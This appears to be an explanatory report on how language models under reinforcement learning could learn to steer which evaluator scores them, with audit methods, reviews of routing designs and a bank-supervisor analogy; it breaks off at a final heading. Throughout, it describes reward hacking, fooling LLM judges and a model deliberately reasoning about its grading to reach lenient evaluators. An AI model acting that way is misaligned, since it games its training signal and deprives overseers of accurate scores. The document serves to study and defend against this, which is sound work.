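# Can an AI model in training learn to steer which evaluator judges it?

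## What it means for a model to steer its evaluator

Developers train large language models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. Many training pipelines now contain several evaluators and a router, which is a rule or model that decides which evaluator scores a given output. If the output influences that decision and some evaluators are more lenient than others, training can reward a model for getting its outputs sent to a lenient evaluator as well as for doing good work. Steering is a learned change in a model's outputs that makes a more lenient evaluator more likely to score them.

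For example, a model might be trained on mathematics questions with instructions to put its final result in a box, which a simple program can recognise. If the router finds a box, it sends the answer to a program that compares the boxed result with a reference answer. If it finds none, it sends the answer to a second language model, which reads the text and decides whether it agrees with the reference. Either evaluator returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject", and training uses this score to update the model. Including the second evaluator is sensible because a correct answer in an unexpected format would otherwise receive a score of 0.

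The two evaluators make different mistakes, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, reports error rates for both kinds of evaluator on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the program grades boxed answers and the language model grades the rest, at these rates a wrong answer gets full marks about one time in three without a box and never with one. Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, seven with a box and one without, and the language model accepts the unboxed one. The update then makes unboxed answers more likely. Over many hard questions, such updates can teach the model to leave out the box even if its mathematics doesn't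 improve.

### How scores change a model

The model under training is the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is usually the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, obtains a numerical reward for each, and changes the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable. For each answer, the update multiplies the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely by a single number for how good the answer was. In the usual set-up, the policy learns from the evaluator only through that number, which does not identify the evaluator that produced it.

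Several kinds of evaluator can supply the number. Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to score or compare outputs. A verifier is a program or model that checks an output against a reference answer or a test. An LLM judge is a language model prompted with scoring instructions. For open-ended tasks, the prompt often contains a rubric, which splits quality into explicit criteria that the judge can assess one at a time (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). People can also score outputs directly, at much greater expense.

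Two evaluators of the same type, built for the same task, can differ in strictness because of their settings alone. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematical verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) treats verifiers as exact in mathematics and code and as proxies nearly everywhere else, but the audit shows that mathematical verifiers can be inexact too.

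Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning models, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, an evaluator scores each one, and the algorithm computes an "advantage":

advantage = (score of this answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. In the example above, the one accepted answer has an advantage of about +2.5, and each of the seven rejected answers has one of about −0.35. If all eight had gone to the lenient evaluator and it had accepted them all, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. Subtracting the mean cancels any leniency that applies equally to the whole group, so steering depends on a difference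 in leniency between evaluators that score answers to the same prompt.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons between answers. In its online form, the policy writes two or more answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the better of a pair. The update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring both against a frozen copy of an earlier model. If an evaluator is equally generous to both answers, its generosity has no effect on the update. A change of evaluator matters only if the new one would pick the other answer, so a lenient evaluator here is one that tolerates a particular weakness.

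### Why pipelines use several evaluators

Cost is the most obvious reason. A training run may need scores for millions of answers, and the most capable language models are expensive to query at that scale. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses or writes a scoring tool for each query. It used about 80% fewer tokens from paid models and 75% fewer hours of training hardware than a setup with GPT-5 as the LLM judge throughout.

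Evaluators also have different strengths. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, note that the top-ranked reward model on the benchmark RewardBench 2 beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but falls behind it on factual accuracy. Running every reward model on every answer would make use of these different strengths, but it multiplies the computation by the number of models, and the models may disagree. A router calls only one reward model per decision. Wu and Lu add that relying on a single reward model can lead the policy to overfit to that model's quirks, so using several evaluators can help defend against reward hacking (gaining reward through faults in the scoring instead of better work).

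Large developers divide grading in a similar way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, rule-based verifiers and test cases are enough for tasks that are easy to check, while a language model with rubrics scores those that are hard to check. The same distinction applies within mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based verifiers and found that a strong model-based verifier became highly important when answers were harder to check.

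Routing creates no steering problem if the router uses only the prompt. But the routers of Feng and colleagues and of Wu and Lu also use the policy's answer, because an evaluator's reliability can depend on the answer as well as the question.

### Fooling an evaluator, and legitimate specialisation

Most documented reward hacking involves one fixed evaluator. The paper on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes training an agent against the benchmark's own verifier, which relied partly on an LLM judge. The agent learned to embed increasingly complex code in its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led to false positives, meaning bad work that an evaluator accepts. Adding a style check stopped the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a slower version. A weak verifier scored answers to medical questions, and a stronger reference panel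 checked its verdicts without supplying any reward. The rate of incorrect credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training.

A thought experiment can distinguish steering from fooling an evaluator. The same evaluator judges two versions of an answer, one with a suspicious feature and one with that feature removed. If the verdict changes but the quality of the work doesn't, the feature fooled the evaluator. In a pure case of steering, the verdict stays the same, because the feature only determines which evaluator receives the answer. In the mathematics pipeline, for example, the missing box doesn't persuade the second language model, which would have accepted a third of wrong answers anyway. A developer can patch an evaluator against a trick, but that patch doesn't stop a policy from influencing which evaluator receives its answers. A policy can also do both, by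 steering towards an evaluator it has learned to fool.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered an exact verifier so that it rejected every answer in English, correct or not. For the policy, this is equivalent to a router that sends English answers to an evaluator that rejects everything and all other answers to a fair one. In those terms, a Qwen model learned to reach the fair evaluator by answering in Chinese, while an OLMo model reached it by inserting repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its text.

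Legitimate specialisation can look like steering in the logs. If a policy learns to answer programming questions with working programs, more of its output will reach the test suite, and its scores may rise. The router is then working as intended, by sending work to the evaluator most competent to assess it. A rise in scores after a change of route is also ambiguous, because the earlier scores may have been too low. The strict program in the mathematics example wrongly rejected a tenth of correct answers, so a policy that moves correct work away from it may only be receiving the reward that work should have earned. TinyV, a system that Gupta and Joshi describe, recovers such reward by design, consulting a small model whenever a rule-based verifier rejects an answer.

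The distinction depends on whether the receiving evaluator judges the work more accurately or just more generously. Comparing the pipeline's evaluators with each other cannot show which is true. That requires an outside standard, such as a reference panel of trusted evaluators that never supply training reward and are used only to check those that do.

### Four conditions for steering

Ordinary training will tend to produce steering when four conditions hold together:

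1. The output affects the route.
2. The evaluators differ in leniency on work of equal quality.
3. The policy already produces the steering feature some of the time. (A steering feature is the property of an output, such as its format, language, length or topic, that changes where the router sends it.)
4. The reward gained by reaching the lenient evaluator exceeds any reward lost because the feature makes the work worse.

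Output-dependent routing, in which the router reads something the policy produced, satisfies the first condition. A router that reads only the prompt normally sends every answer in a GRPO group to the same evaluator, and wording and format then can't improve an answer's position in the group by changing which evaluator judges it.

The difference in the second condition is the leniency gap, which can vary. In the MATH-500 figures, the language model is 33.6 percentage points more lenient than the program on wrong answers but 5.8 points stricter on correct ones. If those rates carried over to the example pipeline, a policy that solved half its problems would earn an average of 0.45 per boxed answer and 0.59 per unboxed one. The advantage of leaving answers unboxed would disappear only once the policy was right about 85% of the time. The incentive to steer is therefore strongest on the problems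 the policy finds hardest, which are also where developers most need an accurate score.

Reinforcement learning can only amplify what it samples, so the feature must already occur. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for policies that fool a single evaluator. They trained a small model with GRPO against LLM judges that accept certain degenerate answers, such as a lone opening brace. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the LLM judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only six. So even a large leniency gap may do no harm for a long time if the policy doesn't happen to find it.

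The degenerate patterns were so rare in the base policy (19 of 174,760 answers) that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them through fine-tuning before exploitation would begin. That rarity is less reassuring for steering, because steering features are often ordinary variation. Without any planting, policies write both long and short answers, use or omit lists, and sometimes leave out the box.

The last condition concerns loss of reward, and a policy's work can get worse without losing reward. Egashira and colleagues trained policies with a faulty verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, and its true performance levelled off below what a sound verifier would have produced. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code-like text with an arbitrary number at the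 end, and its true performance collapsed to nearly zero. Training didn't correct this because the verifier still accepted the answers. In further runs, the triggers were three-word phrases, and the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Rare phrases that went with worse answers faded away. A steering feature that harms the work may fade in the same way if it starts out rare and the evaluators it leads to can still tell good work from bad.

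### Steering without intent

None of the four conditions requires the policy to know that a router exists. The training update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so a policy can learn to steer simply because unboxed answers scored well with the evaluator they were sent to and then became more common.

A model could also come to steer its evaluator by reasoning about how it is graded. It might infer from its instructions, or from general knowledge of how developers train models, that answers in a certain format go to a more lenient evaluator, and adopt the format for that reason. The scores and resulting updates would be the same as when steering arises from reinforcement alone. But this route depends less on the model already using the format, since a model can deliberately produce a format that would almost never appear by chance. It may also leave evidence in the model's written reasoning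 that a developer could find, which reinforcement alone might not.

People have long knowingly influenced who judges them, something a policy may do blindly. Forum shopping means filing a case in a court that is likely to favour it. Judge shopping is narrower and means filing where one particular favourable judge will hear the case. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging to fall under a more lenient regulator or rule. In all three, the assessors differ and the party being assessed influences which one it gets. Courts and regulators also keep records, and some have changed their assignment rules, so researchers can measure how much assessors differ, how strongly parties respond and which countermeasures work. The comparison is weakest on deterrence. A litigant or firm can weigh the risk of a sanction or a damaged reputation, whereas a policy that steers through blind reinforcement responds only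 to penalties that reach it through the reward.

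## Finding where an output affects who judges it

A policy cannot learn to steer unless its output affects which evaluator scores it. An audit should therefore begin by finding every place in the pipeline where this can happen. The auditor can do most of this search before training starts by reading the code that computes rewards and running the routers on sample answers.

### Mapping the routes

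The first task is to list every evaluator, meaning every part of the system that can set the reward. This includes parts that developers may not think of as evaluators, such as format checks, fallback models and default scores for answers that crash or time out. For example, when Feng and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, they set the reward to zero whenever the model failed to enclose its reasoning in the required markers. That rule is in effect an evaluator that rejects everything, so a policy gains nothing by reaching it. A default is more dangerous when it is higher than the score an answer would otherwise get. If a reward model gives scores from −3 to +3 and the code assigns 0 whenever scoring fails, an answer worth −2 gains two points by making the scorer fail.

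For each router, the auditor then records:

- what it reads when it chooses an evaluator, which might be the prompt, the answer, another evaluator's verdict or a label attached to the dataset;
- what its developers trained it on, and whether it keeps learning during the run;
- whether the policy controls any of that material, including through text it wrote earlier.

It also helps to note when the router chooses an evaluator and how many answers share that choice. If the router chooses before the policy writes anything, the wording of the answer cannot affect the choice.

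The auditor can catch routes missed in the code by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, running only the router, and counting the prompts whose answers go to more than one evaluator. This takes little compute because the evaluators never run. Some routers choose partly at random, so the auditor should fix the random seed or send each answer through several times. A count of zero is evidence only about the kinds of output in the sample, since a rare format could still change the route.

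Some outputs affect which evaluator judges them, as when the box is missing, while others affect only which evaluators judge later outputs. Training credits each output with its own reward, so an output that only changes how the router treats other prompts next week gets no reward for that change.

### Routers that read only the prompt

The simplest routers choose an evaluator by the type of task. Feng and colleagues assigned evaluators this way by hand, as a comparison for their own system, RLAR. A program compared final numbers in mathematics, test cases checked code, a reward model scored conversation, and translations received the average of a word-overlap measure and a specialised reward model's score. The policy's output had no effect on which of these evaluators scored it.

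A trained model can also choose the evaluator when prompts arrive without labels. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained a small reward model for each of five datasets and a router that picks one based on the prompt's domain. This setup identified the preferred answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a single reward model trained on all five datasets. They did not train a policy with it.

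In both designs, the router stays fixed once training begins. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, instead built a router that learns during the run. It chooses one of four reward models for each batch of 16 prompts and treats the choice as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the payoff of that option only. It must balance trying unfamiliar options against using the one that has paid best so far. The algorithm in LASeR, called LinUCB, gives each reward model *k* a score:

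score of *k* = c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

The context c is a list of numbers that represents the batch. The weights θₖ hold what the algorithm has learned about which contexts suit reward model *k*, so c·θₖ is the predicted payoff. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant α. The matrix Aₖ records the contexts in which the router has already used that reward model, and the bonus shrinks as similar contexts accumulate. The router picks the reward model with the highest score.

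LASeR computes c by running each prompt through the policy, taking the policy's internal representation of the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word), and averaging the results over the batch. The policy writes its answers only after the router has chosen a reward model. It writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model ranks them to form pairs for DPO training. The same reward model therefore judges every answer to a prompt, so no answer can gain an advantage over the others by changing which reward model is chosen.

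After training on the batch, LASeR updates the router, using the negative of the training loss, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the payoff. Reward models whose rankings produce a low loss therefore become more likely to be chosen in similar contexts. The policy influences the router indirectly through both this loss and its own representations, which the router uses as context.

Reports differ on how much LinUCB varies its choice of reward model in practice. Nguyen and colleagues found that it used one reward model for about half of the mathematics requests in a set of real chatbot conversations and favoured two others for creative writing. Wu and Lu, working with a different set of reward models, found that it often settled on a single one after a few batches. Once that happens, the model in training can't steer which reward model judges it, but the whole run then depends on how lenient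 that reward model is.

### Routers that read the answers

Wu and Lu criticise LASeR for using only the prompt. Their system, BayesianRouter, chooses an evaluator separately for each pair of answers, using the prompt and both answers. A small language model encodes the prompt with each answer, producing two lists of numbers, e and e′. The router combines their sum e + e′ and their absolute difference |e − e′| into one representation of the pair, h. Swapping the answers does not change h, because neither the sum nor the absolute difference depends on their order.

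Before training, Wu and Lu ran four reward models on about 50,000 pairs with known human preferences and recorded which ones chose correctly. From these records they learned a starting set of weights for each reward model. During training, the router holds a probability distribution over each reward model's weights instead of a single estimate. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one set of weights at random from each distribution and acting as if the draws were true:

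wₙ drawn from N(μₙ, Σₙ) for each reward model *n*; choose the *n* with the highest h·wₙ

The chosen reward model ranks the two answers, and the policy trains on that ranking. The router's feedback is the negative DPO loss on that pair, again rescaled, and it updates only the distribution of the reward model that ranked the pair. Reward models that have ranked few pairs keep wide distributions, so the router still selects them on some draws.

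Wu and Lu do not discuss steering, but their design permits it. Because DPO compares two answers, steering works only if a feature of one answer leads the router to pick a reward model that scores that answer higher. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one uses a bulleted list and the other uses plain prose. One reward model in the pool scores lists higher, and another scores prose higher. The difference |e − e′| can encode the contrast between list and prose. If the router tends to send such pairs to the reward model that favours lists, the list usually wins and the policy learns to write more lists.

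The random draws weaken this effect but don't remove it. If two reward models have average scores of 0.6 and 0.5 on a pair, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the draws are independent, the router picks the lower-scoring model about 24% of the time. A feature that raises that model's average to 0.7 increases this to about 76%. The distributions narrow as the router gathers feedback, and with standard deviations of 0.02, the same feature would move the router from almost never picking that model to almost always picking it. BayesianRouter is therefore likely to become more steerable as training goes on, if the reward models still differ.

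RLAR uses an AI agent running on GPT-5 to choose how each response is scored. The agent receives the query, the policy's response and a reference answer, and selects a suitable scoring tool from its library. If the library has none, the agent either searches a public repository for a reward model or writes a new checking program, and adds the result to the library after some tests. One of RLAR's prompts contains a question and an answer, and includes an instruction to label the task in up to three words, such as "translation". If a policy answered a mathematics question with a long discussion, the task might be labelled "explanation" instead of "math solving", and the answer might then be scored by a general reward model instead of a numerical check. Feng and colleagues do not report this happening.

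Whether a model can steer RLAR in practice depends on whether the agent chooses a reward function once per query or separately for each answer. The paper leaves this unclear. Its formal description gives the response to the router, but it also describes RLAR as assigning reward functions to individual queries. Training sampled eight answers per query. No answer can gain by looking like a different task if the agent applies one choice to all eight, but if it chooses separately, the answers compete partly on how the agent classifies them. An auditor would need to check in the code whether the system stores and reuses the agent's choice.

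RLAR also makes the evaluators harder to list, because its agent adds new ones. The agent wrote 118 checking programs, of which 112 ran, and successfully deployed 10 of the 21 reward models it retrieved. The programs included checks for length and for particular keywords, which a policy can satisfy without doing better work. When the agent found no specialised reward model, it used a general one. Essay writing and filling in missing text accounted for 91% of those cases. One reward model received 52.5% of all calls, so an auditor short of time could start with the outputs that affect whether work goes to that model.

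Sometimes the router is inside a single evaluator. Namgoong and colleagues built a reward model containing several small expert networks and a gate that picks two of them for each input. The input includes the answer, so the policy can influence which experts score it. Because the experts are not separate evaluators that a developer could reassign, it is more practical to treat the reward model as one evaluator whose leniency varies with the input, and to test it for ways of being fooled.

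### Cascades, escalation and panels

In a rule-then-model cascade, a program that needs little compute checks the answer first, and a language model checks it again only if the program rejects it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. When widely used rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. In a test on one dataset, a small language model re-examined the rejected answers and accepted half of the correct ones. Of all the answers it accepted, 70% were correct.

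The output affects the route here because the program's verdict depends on the answer, but the policy has little to gain from steering. The program rejects almost every wrong answer in any format, so wrong answers already reach the language model, which is the more lenient evaluator. A correct answer in an unusual format also reaches it, but the policy then only risks losing a reward that the program would have given for a standard format. The policy still has an incentive to fool the language model, and some policies learned to do so when Huang and colleagues trained with cascades.

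The incentive to steer would return if the code were changed slightly so that the program sends an answer to the second evaluator only when it finds no final result to compare, and any rejection by the program is final. The pipeline with boxed and unboxed answers works this way. A diagram might show both versions as "rule, then model", so the auditor must check which outcomes trigger the second evaluator.

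Escalation is similar, but uncertainty triggers it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model to compare pairs of answers and sent the pairs with high uncertainty to an LLM judge, the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The uncertainty measure rises as a pair becomes less like the reward model's training data. The researchers tried several thresholds during training, which sent between 6.6% and 18.3% of pairs to the judge.

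The policy writes both answers, so it can affect how familiar they look, but it is harder to predict which evaluator it would steer them toward. Unusual answers go to DeepSeek-R1, which is more accurate overall. A policy with a weakness that only DeepSeek-R1 notices would therefore gain by keeping its answers familiar. If DeepSeek-R1 is more lenient than the other evaluator about some weakness, the policy would gain by writing something unusual. A stronger evaluator is not necessarily stricter, so the auditor needs to measure leniency separately for each kind of weakness.

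Escalation also changes how much a verdict affects the reward. The reward model's preference is a graded difference in reward. If it gives one answer a 73% chance of being better, the difference is 1. Xu and colleagues treat a clear verdict from the judge as nearly certain. At 99% certainty, for example, the difference would be 4.6. A small change in wording that moves a pair across the threshold could therefore change the reward substantially, even if both evaluators prefer the same answer. Xu and colleagues justify the high value by assuming that the judge is reliable, but an answer that the judge wrongly favours receives the same large bonus.

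A panel avoids routing because every evaluator scores every answer. If the pipeline averages the scores of several reward models or LLM judges, the policy has no choice of evaluator to influence. Some panels, however, favor pairs of answers on which the evaluators agree. In one comparison method, Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of answers to each query and kept the ten on which the reward models agreed most. Wu and Lu tested a method that gives less weight to pairs on which the panel disagrees. Under either rule, a feature that divides the evaluators removes an answer from training or reduces its influence. This protects bad answers from correction but also denies them reward, so it is a weak form of control over who judges them.

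### Indirect routes

A router that reads only the prompt may still read text the policy wrote, because the prompt for the third turn of a conversation contains the assistant's replies from the first two. The policy has no control over those replies if they come from the training data, but if it wrote them during training, it can change the subject, language or format before the router chooses an evaluator. For example, if the policy offers to explain a calculation as a story and the simulated user accepts, a domain router could send the next answer to an evaluator for creative writing.

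When an early reply changes the subject and a later reply is judged more leniently as a result, a single reward for the whole conversation reinforces both replies. If each turn is rewarded separately, the early reply gets no credit for the later one's easier treatment. The same applies to agents that work in many steps, because the files they write and the results they produce may become part of what a router reads later. None of the papers on these routers examines such cases, but they follow from how a prompt is put together.

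Routers that learn during the run create another way for outputs to affect which reward model judges them. LASeR and BayesianRouter both favour reward models whose decisions lead to a low training loss. The DPO loss is low when the policy already leans towards the reward model's preferred answer more than its frozen reference copy does. Nguyen and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that a reward model gives informative and consistent rankings. It could also mean that the reward model favours the policy's existing tendencies, including bad ones.

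There is some evidence that the loss is useful despite this ambiguity. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a signal based on whether the preferred answers were actually correct, average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 76.3% to 73.9%. The comparison doesn't rule out a gradual drift towards lenient evaluators, because it measured the policy's accuracy and not the leniency of the reward models the router chose. Such drift would differ from ordinary steering, since an output isn't rewarded for changing which evaluator judges a later one. A model that reasoned about its own training could still try to exploit its outputs' effect on which evaluators judge later ones.

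Developers can prevent this by freezing the router, and one result suggests that doing so may lower accuracy only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues used a router trained on chatbot conversations for reasoning tasks, without updating it further. Average accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.3% for a router that kept learning. However, the context given to LASeR's router would still change even if the router's weights were frozen, because LASeR computes that context with the policy being trained. A separate encoder, like the one in BayesianRouter, would remove that dependence but require some extra computation.

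Retraining the evaluators has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could feed the judge's verdicts on uncertain pairs back into the reward model. That would make similar answers more familiar to the reward model and so change which later pairs go to the judge. In RLAR, a response that prompts the agent to add a new tool changes the options available for later queries. An auditor should therefore repeat the mapping whenever a router, a reward model or the tool library changes.

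None of the papers on these designs tests whether a policy learns to steer which evaluator judges it. The conclusions about steering are inferences from the designs. The account of what each router reads is based on the published descriptions, except for the parsing variant of the cascade, which is hypothetical.

| Design | What the router reads | Steerable by the output? | Through what |
|---|---|---|---|
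| Fixed domain router | Task label or prompt | No, if the policy wrote none of the prompt | Earlier turns, if the policy wrote them |
| LASeR | Average representation of a batch of prompts | Not by competing answers to the same prompt; indirectly over time | The policy's representations of prompts, and the training loss that updates the router |
| BayesianRouter | Prompt and both answers | Yes | Any feature that changes the pair's representation; also the training loss |
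| RLAR | Query, response and reference answer | Yes, if the agent chooses a tool for each response; no, if it chooses once per query | The apparent type of task; additions to the tool library |
| Cascade that passes on every rejected answer | The rule's verdict | The route varies, but steering brings little gain | Wrong answers reach the model in any format |
| Cascade that passes on only answers it cannot parse | Whether the program finds a final result | Yes | Answer format |
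| Escalation of uncertain pairs | Prompt and both answers | Yes | How closely the answers resemble the reward model's training data |
| Reward model with internal experts | Prompt and answer | Yes, but within one evaluator | Any feature that changes the gate's choice |
| Panel with fixed weights | Nothing | No | None |
| Panel that filters or weights by agreement | The evaluators' verdicts | Weakly | Features on which the evaluators disagree |

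## Measuring how lenient each evaluator is

Once an auditor has found a route that outputs can influence, the next task is to measure the leniency gap between the evaluators that route connects. Training logs record every score each evaluator gave, but averages of those scores can exaggerate the gap, hide it or reverse its direction.

### Why raw averages mislead

A router rarely sends the same mix of work to every evaluator. In the mathematics pipeline, for example, a policy that is stuck on a problem may be more likely to leave out the box, so the language model would receive more of the wrong answers. The average score it gives would then depend on the quality of those answers as well as its leniency.

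In this invented example, a router splits 200 answers, half strong and half weak, between evaluators A and B, sending most of the weak ones to B.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong answers received | 90 | 10 |
| Weak answers received | 10 | 90 |
| Chance of accepting a strong answer | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of accepting a weak answer | 20% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate in the training logs | 74% | 45% |
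| Acceptance rate if it scored all 200 answers | 50% | 65% |

B is more likely than A to accept an answer, whether the answer is strong or weak. When both evaluators score all 200 answers, B is more lenient by 15 percentage points, but in the logs A looks more lenient by 29 points. An auditor who trusted the logs would watch for steering towards A, even though a policy with a weak answer would double its chance of acceptance by steering towards B.

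The remedy is to have every evaluator score the same outputs:

1. Sample several hundred outputs from the current policy. Include outputs from every route, with and without any suspected steering feature.
2. Run every evaluator on every output, using the same prompts, reference answers and settings as in training. No evaluator should see another's scores.
3. For each output, subtract A's score from B's. The average of these differences is B's leniency relative to A.
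4. Repeat the calculation separately for good and bad work, using known answers or a reference panel to decide which is which.

Because the evaluators score identical work, differences in quality cancel out, and a fairly small sample is enough. Suppose that of 400 answers, B accepts 70 that A rejects and A accepts 10 that B rejects. B's acceptance rate is then 15 percentage points higher than A's, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The extra computation is also modest, since the auditor runs all the evaluators only on a sample, not on the whole training run.

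The fourth step matters because a single average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions on good and bad work, like those between the program and the language model on MATH-500. For pipelines that train on comparisons, the auditor should instead record how often two evaluators prefer different answers, and which features the preferred answers share.

### Federal and state bank supervisors

When evaluators can't all score the same output, perhaps because expert graders have too little time, they can take turns on a fixed schedule. Federal and state bank supervisors in the US do this, and Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used the rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to measure how much the two differ.

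Banks chartered by a US state have two supervisors, a state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Before the mid-1990s, both agencies examined many banks every time. A 1994 law meant to reduce the regulatory burden led them to alternate, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Both agencies apply the same rules and rating scale.

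The schedule is what makes the comparison fair. Banks can switch regulators by changing their charter, so a simple comparison of average ratings would mix the strictness of each regulator with the kind of bank it attracts. Under rotation, the calendar decides whose turn it is, whatever the bank's condition. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare ratings within each bank, using a model of this form:

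rating = bank effect + quarter effect + gap × (1 if the supervisor is federal, 0 if state) + error

The bank effect accounts for whatever is permanently good or bad about a bank, and the quarter effect for conditions that all banks share at the time. This leaves the gap between the two kinds of supervisor.

Agarwal and colleagues' 2013 revision of the paper covers 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors' ratings were 0.095 points worse on average. Because ratings rarely change, this gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time (a standard deviation of 0.31). The gap was largest for management, the component on which examiners have the most discretion.

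The difference is clearer in rating changes. Federal supervisors made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, or 1.6 for every one by a state supervisor, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors partly reversed this by making 55% of the upgrades. The headline finding that federal supervisors downgrade "almost twice as frequently" is an average across two agencies that differ widely. Among the banks each shares with the states, the Federal Reserve made 73% of downgrades and the FDIC made 60%. Rotation covers only banks that received a 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the study measures leniency towards apparently healthy banks.

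The same data show how misleading pooled comparisons can be. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled all US banks and thrifts, the Federal Reserve's ratings were 0.188 points worse than those of state regulators. Comparing ratings within the same bank and adjusting for the date reduced this gap to 0.103. Two other federal regulators, which supervise nationally chartered banks and thrifts, looked stricter than the states by 0.130 and 0.165 points in the pooled data. Those gaps disappeared within the same bank, although few banks moved between these regulators and the estimates are very uncertain. The pooled comparison had already adjusted for each bank's size, capital, profits and bad loans. An auditor who adjusts training logs for answer length or question difficulty could likewise miss other differences in the work each evaluator receives.

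#### Which supervisor was right?

This can't be determined from the gap alone, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. When federal supervisors had rated a bank much worse than state supervisors had, it was more likely to later be classed as a problem bank (rated 4 or 5). A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood, even after adjusting for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. These results suggest that state supervisors were missing or tolerating real problems. However, they are correlations, and the first is partly circular because supervisors decide which banks are problem banks. Failures are a more independent check, as a reference panel would be for an AI evaluator.

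Banks also changed their behavior under federal supervision, reporting more bad loans, holding slightly more capital and earning lower profits, while their lending grew at the same rate. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before a federal examination. If banks were correcting problems before the stricter examiner arrived, the measured gap between examiners understates the real one. Scoring stored outputs avoids this problem, because the outputs can't change between evaluators.

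After examiners began alternating instead of examining banks jointly, ratings improved by 0.081 points compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Banks could not choose whose turn it was, but they now faced the stricter examiner only half the time. Rotating evaluators to measure their leniency can therefore loosen the overall standard if the rotation also supplies the official scores.

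#### Explanations and objections

The explanation for the gap changed between versions of the paper. Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 working paper suggested that banks had partly "captured" their state supervisors. Most state agencies are funded by fees that rise with a bank's assets, and the states were especially lenient towards large banks. States with more examiners per bank and states with more experienced examiners also appeared more lenient, perhaps because those examiners had closer ties to the industry.

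In the 2013 revision, the result for experience reversed, and states with more experienced examiners were stricter. The number of examiners per bank no longer mattered. The strongest factor was the local economy. A rise of one standard deviation in state unemployment widened the gap by about half. States were still more lenient towards large banks, but the researchers now noted that large banks also employ more local people and are harder to assess. They found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* gives local economic conditions as an explanation and resources as a partial one, and again finds no support for self-interest.

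The estimates changed less than the explanations between the working paper and the revision a year later. The working paper attributed 76% of downgrades to the Federal Reserve and 65% to the FDIC in their respective groups, compared with 73% and 60% in the revision. The upgrade estimates were less stable. The working paper found that the FDIC made more upgrades than the states did, while the revision found that it made fewer. The finding that federal supervisors downgrade more often is therefore much firmer than any explanation for it. An auditor of AI evaluators can likewise measure a gap in leniency without first explaining it.

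Supervisors objected to the working paper when it appeared. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an article by Rehm in the trade newspaper American Banker, quoted California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, who argued that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied that such changes would not push ratings in the same direction for 15 years. His reply is convincing because nothing in the order of the rotation would make federal examiners consistently arrive just after a bank has deteriorated. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, objected that state and federal supervisors talk constantly and that the main difference is who signs the report. If so, their ratings are not independent, but sharing information should bring the ratings closer together, so it can't easily explain the gap.

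### How much LLM judges differ

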